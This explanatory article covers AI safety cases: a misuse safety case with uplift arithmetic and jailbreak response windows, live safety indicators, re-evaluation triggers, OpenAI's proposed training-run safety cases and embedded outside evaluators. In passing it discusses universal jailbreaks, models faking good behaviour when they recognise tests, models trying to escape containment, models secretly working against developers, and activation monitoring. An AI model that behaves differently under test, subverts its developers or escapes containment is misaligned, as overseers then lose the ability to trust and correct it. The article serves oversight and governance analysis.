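The developer patches the tested system after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, but patches the public system only every 24 hours, so the tested system is harder to beat. Clymer and colleagues still call this setup conservative, because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, the test overstates how well the public system is protected.

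The developer also has to show that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Part of the evidence is that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to go undetected in safety testing. The developer has to check this again for every new model, especially now that models recognise tests more often.

### Turning attackers' effort into risk

The "uplift model" estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what attackers could do without it. For any situation,

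risk = *a* × *D* × the average of *p*(*t*),

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work. The average is over how long different attackers are willing to keep trying. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

Safeguards lower the risk by wasting attackers' time. Suppose an attacker needs *w* days of useful work with an unprotected assistant, and safeguards add *E* days of looking for jailbreaks. Then

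chance with the protected assistant after *w* + *E* days = chance with the unprotected one after *w* days.

In an example with invented numbers, 10 novices a year each work for 100 days, and a success causes $1 billion of damage. Each useful day with the assistant adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, and the safeguards make the novices lose four days for every useful one.

| Situation | Useful days with the assistant | Chance of success | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
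|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 1% | $100 million | |
| Unprotected assistant | 100 | 10% | $1,000 million | $900 million |
| Protected assistant | 20 | 2% | $200 million | $100 million |

If *T* is $500 million a year, the developer can release the protected assistant but not the unprotected one.

The model can produce a negative uplift, which the developer should count as zero because a real attacker would stop using the assistant. For example, if attackers lost 19 days to the safeguards for every useful day, they would get five useful days and a 0.5% chance of success, which is lower than with no assistant. The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant also seems to contain a misprint. It uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, and with that curve the uplift could never be above zero.

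The inputs are a bigger problem than the formulas, because nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack next year or how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and take several of them from expert surveys.

### How long the developer has to respond

Now suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak for the assistant in the example, and getting past the safeguards no longer takes any time. The risk doesn't jump at once, because attackers who finish the next day have had 99 slow days. Someone who finishes *s* days after the jailbreak has had

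*s* + (100 − *s*) / 5 = 20 + 0.8*s* useful days.

The yearly rate of added damage is then $100 million plus $8 million for each day since the jailbreak. It reaches the $500 million threshold on day 50. If the red team takes 14 days to discover the jailbreak, the developer has 36 days left. A repair that takes 30 days is ready on day 44, when the rate is $452 million.

The repair stops the rate from rising, but attackers keep the progress they have made. The rate stays at $452 million until day 100 and doesn't return to $100 million until day 144.

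An update can shorten the time a developer has to respond to a jailbreak without breaching the threshold at launch. Suppose a new model makes each useful day twice as productive, and the safeguards work as well as before. The added damage is $300 million a year, so the model passes its pre-release test. But once attackers have been using it for 100 days, a universal jailbreak would raise the annual damage by $16 million each day and reach the threshold in 12.5 days, before the red team had found the problem. A developer therefore has to recalculate its time to respond for every version, along with the risk at launch.

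In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, three months pass between the jailbreak and the breach, so a one-month response is fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary. This kind of response would be too slow for a harm that an attacker could cause within a few days, and they leave that case as an open problem. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try.

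The paper gives two different starting points for the month in which the developer must act. In the outline, the month starts when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold, but in the full safety case it starts when the developer identifies risk above the threshold. The earlier start is the one that protects people, because under the later one, the developer in the first example above could wait until day 50, take 30 days to act, and let the rate reach $740 million while keeping its promise.

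The claim that the safeguards will stay in place has the weakest support. The evidence is the developer's own policies and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them. But daily retraining could weaken a filter by accident, and the red team might need days to notice, so a developer would also need a release gate for each retrained filter.

### Linking claims to live measurements

A safety case written as a document does not reflect changes made to the system since its last edit. Engineers working on self-driving cars have tried to fix this by attaching a measurement, called a safety performance indicator, to each claim and setting a limit beyond which the claim no longer holds. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires such indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). People often call a safety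 case with these indicators a dynamic safety case.

Violations can also change how confident the developer is in the whole safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Zacchi, 2026) describes a method that raises confidence slowly while there are no violations and lowers it immediately when one occurs. An ordinary average would change much less, since one violation after 1,000 days without any only moves the failure rate from zero to about 0.1%. Zacchi deliberately gives up some statistical exactness for the faster response.

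Software can also identify which claims an update affects. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) label the parts of a safety case and express each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula. After a change, engineers can search the case for evidence that no longer holds. They demonstrate this on the emergency brake of a driverless factory vehicle. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a similar method, ReASSURE, which also records the resources needed to replace each piece of evidence so that engineers can decide what to redo first.

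For the misuse safety case, a developer might use links like these:

| Claim | Live indicator | Update that should reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests resemble those of real attackers | Share of confirmed misuse unlike anything in the test set | New abilities, such as reading images |
| The red team is better than novices | Whether outsiders find a universal jailbreak first | A new kind of safeguard |
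| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | How often its reasoning mentions a test | New weights |
| Repairs take less than a month | Longest repair in recent drills | A new retraining process |
| The risk estimate is high enough | Latest capability scores | New weights or tools |

Finding no violations is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected them. The developer can check this by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor catches.

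OpenAI already has one indicator that carries a duty to act, though it monitors its own models' behaviour rather than misuse. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. An agent can break into another company's systems in far less than a month, so the response has to be much faster than for misuse.

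### What makes developers re-evaluate

Developers' safety frameworks use simpler triggers for new evaluations, which can be elapsed time, a gain in capability or a particular kind of change. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that companies typically commit to evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

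OpenAI uses all three. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI follows the EU's triggers for updating safety reports, which are the six-month limit and changes to a model. Its older Preparedness Framework covers gains in capability. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It ran more tests, confirmed the finding on 1 September and required stronger safeguards.

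Google and Anthropic also act on capability gains before it is clear that a model poses major new risks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's "early warning alert threshold" after improving at tasks used in cyberattacks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added protections against universal jailbreaks and theft of the weights, although it had not concluded that the model posed major new risks.

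Each trigger misses something. If reviews happen every six months, a company that releases a model every six weeks will release about four between reviews. A capability threshold wouldn't have caught GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because its behaviour had got worse. A list of product changes doesn't show whether attackers have got better. The misuse safety case covers this last gap through continuous red-teaming, which can reopen the argument even when the developer has changed nothing.

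Safety frameworks can change too, and a trigger for re-evaluation is less useful if the company can loosen what it has to do next. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company has already released one, according to the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023.

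### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed structured safety documents for training as well as release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce such a document before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

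A journalist at the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety rules for AI training"), gives the main steps:

1. The training team explains how it will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, contain it and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
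3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem invalidates the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

A model's weights change throughout a training run, so tests of its behaviour go out of date before the run ends. Evidence about containment lasts longer because the containment stays the same while the model learns, but it weakens as the model gets better at finding ways to escape. OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

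That 18 November post reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to customers. OpenAI has not made clear how much of the September proposal is in force. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be a very large improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full.

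### Evaluators inside the companies

Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. It first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. In October, it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether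 it agreed with the removal. So far, only METR has this level of access, so it is unclear how much Accenture will see.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
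| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment resembles an outside check of a safety case. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't object to a finding on the grounds that it is unfavourable.

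Still, the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. These are short projects with an agreed scope, and the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages or talk to whomever they like. thezvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In October, OpenAI had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

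### The developer as author and examiner

In most of these arrangements, the company that wants to release a model also writes the safety case, picks the experts and judges the result, so it has many chances to favour itself. In the misuse safety case, 6 of the 11 most detailed claims rely at least partly on expert judgement. The threshold matters even more. With the same evidence, the protected assistant in the example passes easily at *T* = $500 million and fails at $50 million. Newman and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't choose such thresholds alone.

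Self-assessment has some value. OpenAI knew more about GPT-6.1 Astra than any outsider did, and it withheld the model at a commercial cost. A written case also makes self-serving judgements easier to find, because a critic can challenge one claim, such as the three answers a day, instead of disputing whether a product is "safe". But these benefits depend on someone outside the company seeing the case.

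Outside evaluators also have limits. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks six people can't audit a company of Anthropic's size and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Payment and other business ties can also compromise evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, while a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. The science is weak too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about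 settings that weren't tested, so even a fully independent evaluator could approve a bad safety case in good faith.

AI companies test their own products, as drug companies do, but no embedded evaluator can block a model the way the FDA can refuse a drug. Under OpenAI's training proposal, only the company's own executives hold vetoes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, but to do what the FDA does, it would need to be independent of its founders and able to stop a release. Until then, an evaluator's strongest tool is the right to publish. METR has that right at Anthropic, but Transluce lacks it for models that OpenAI keeps internal.
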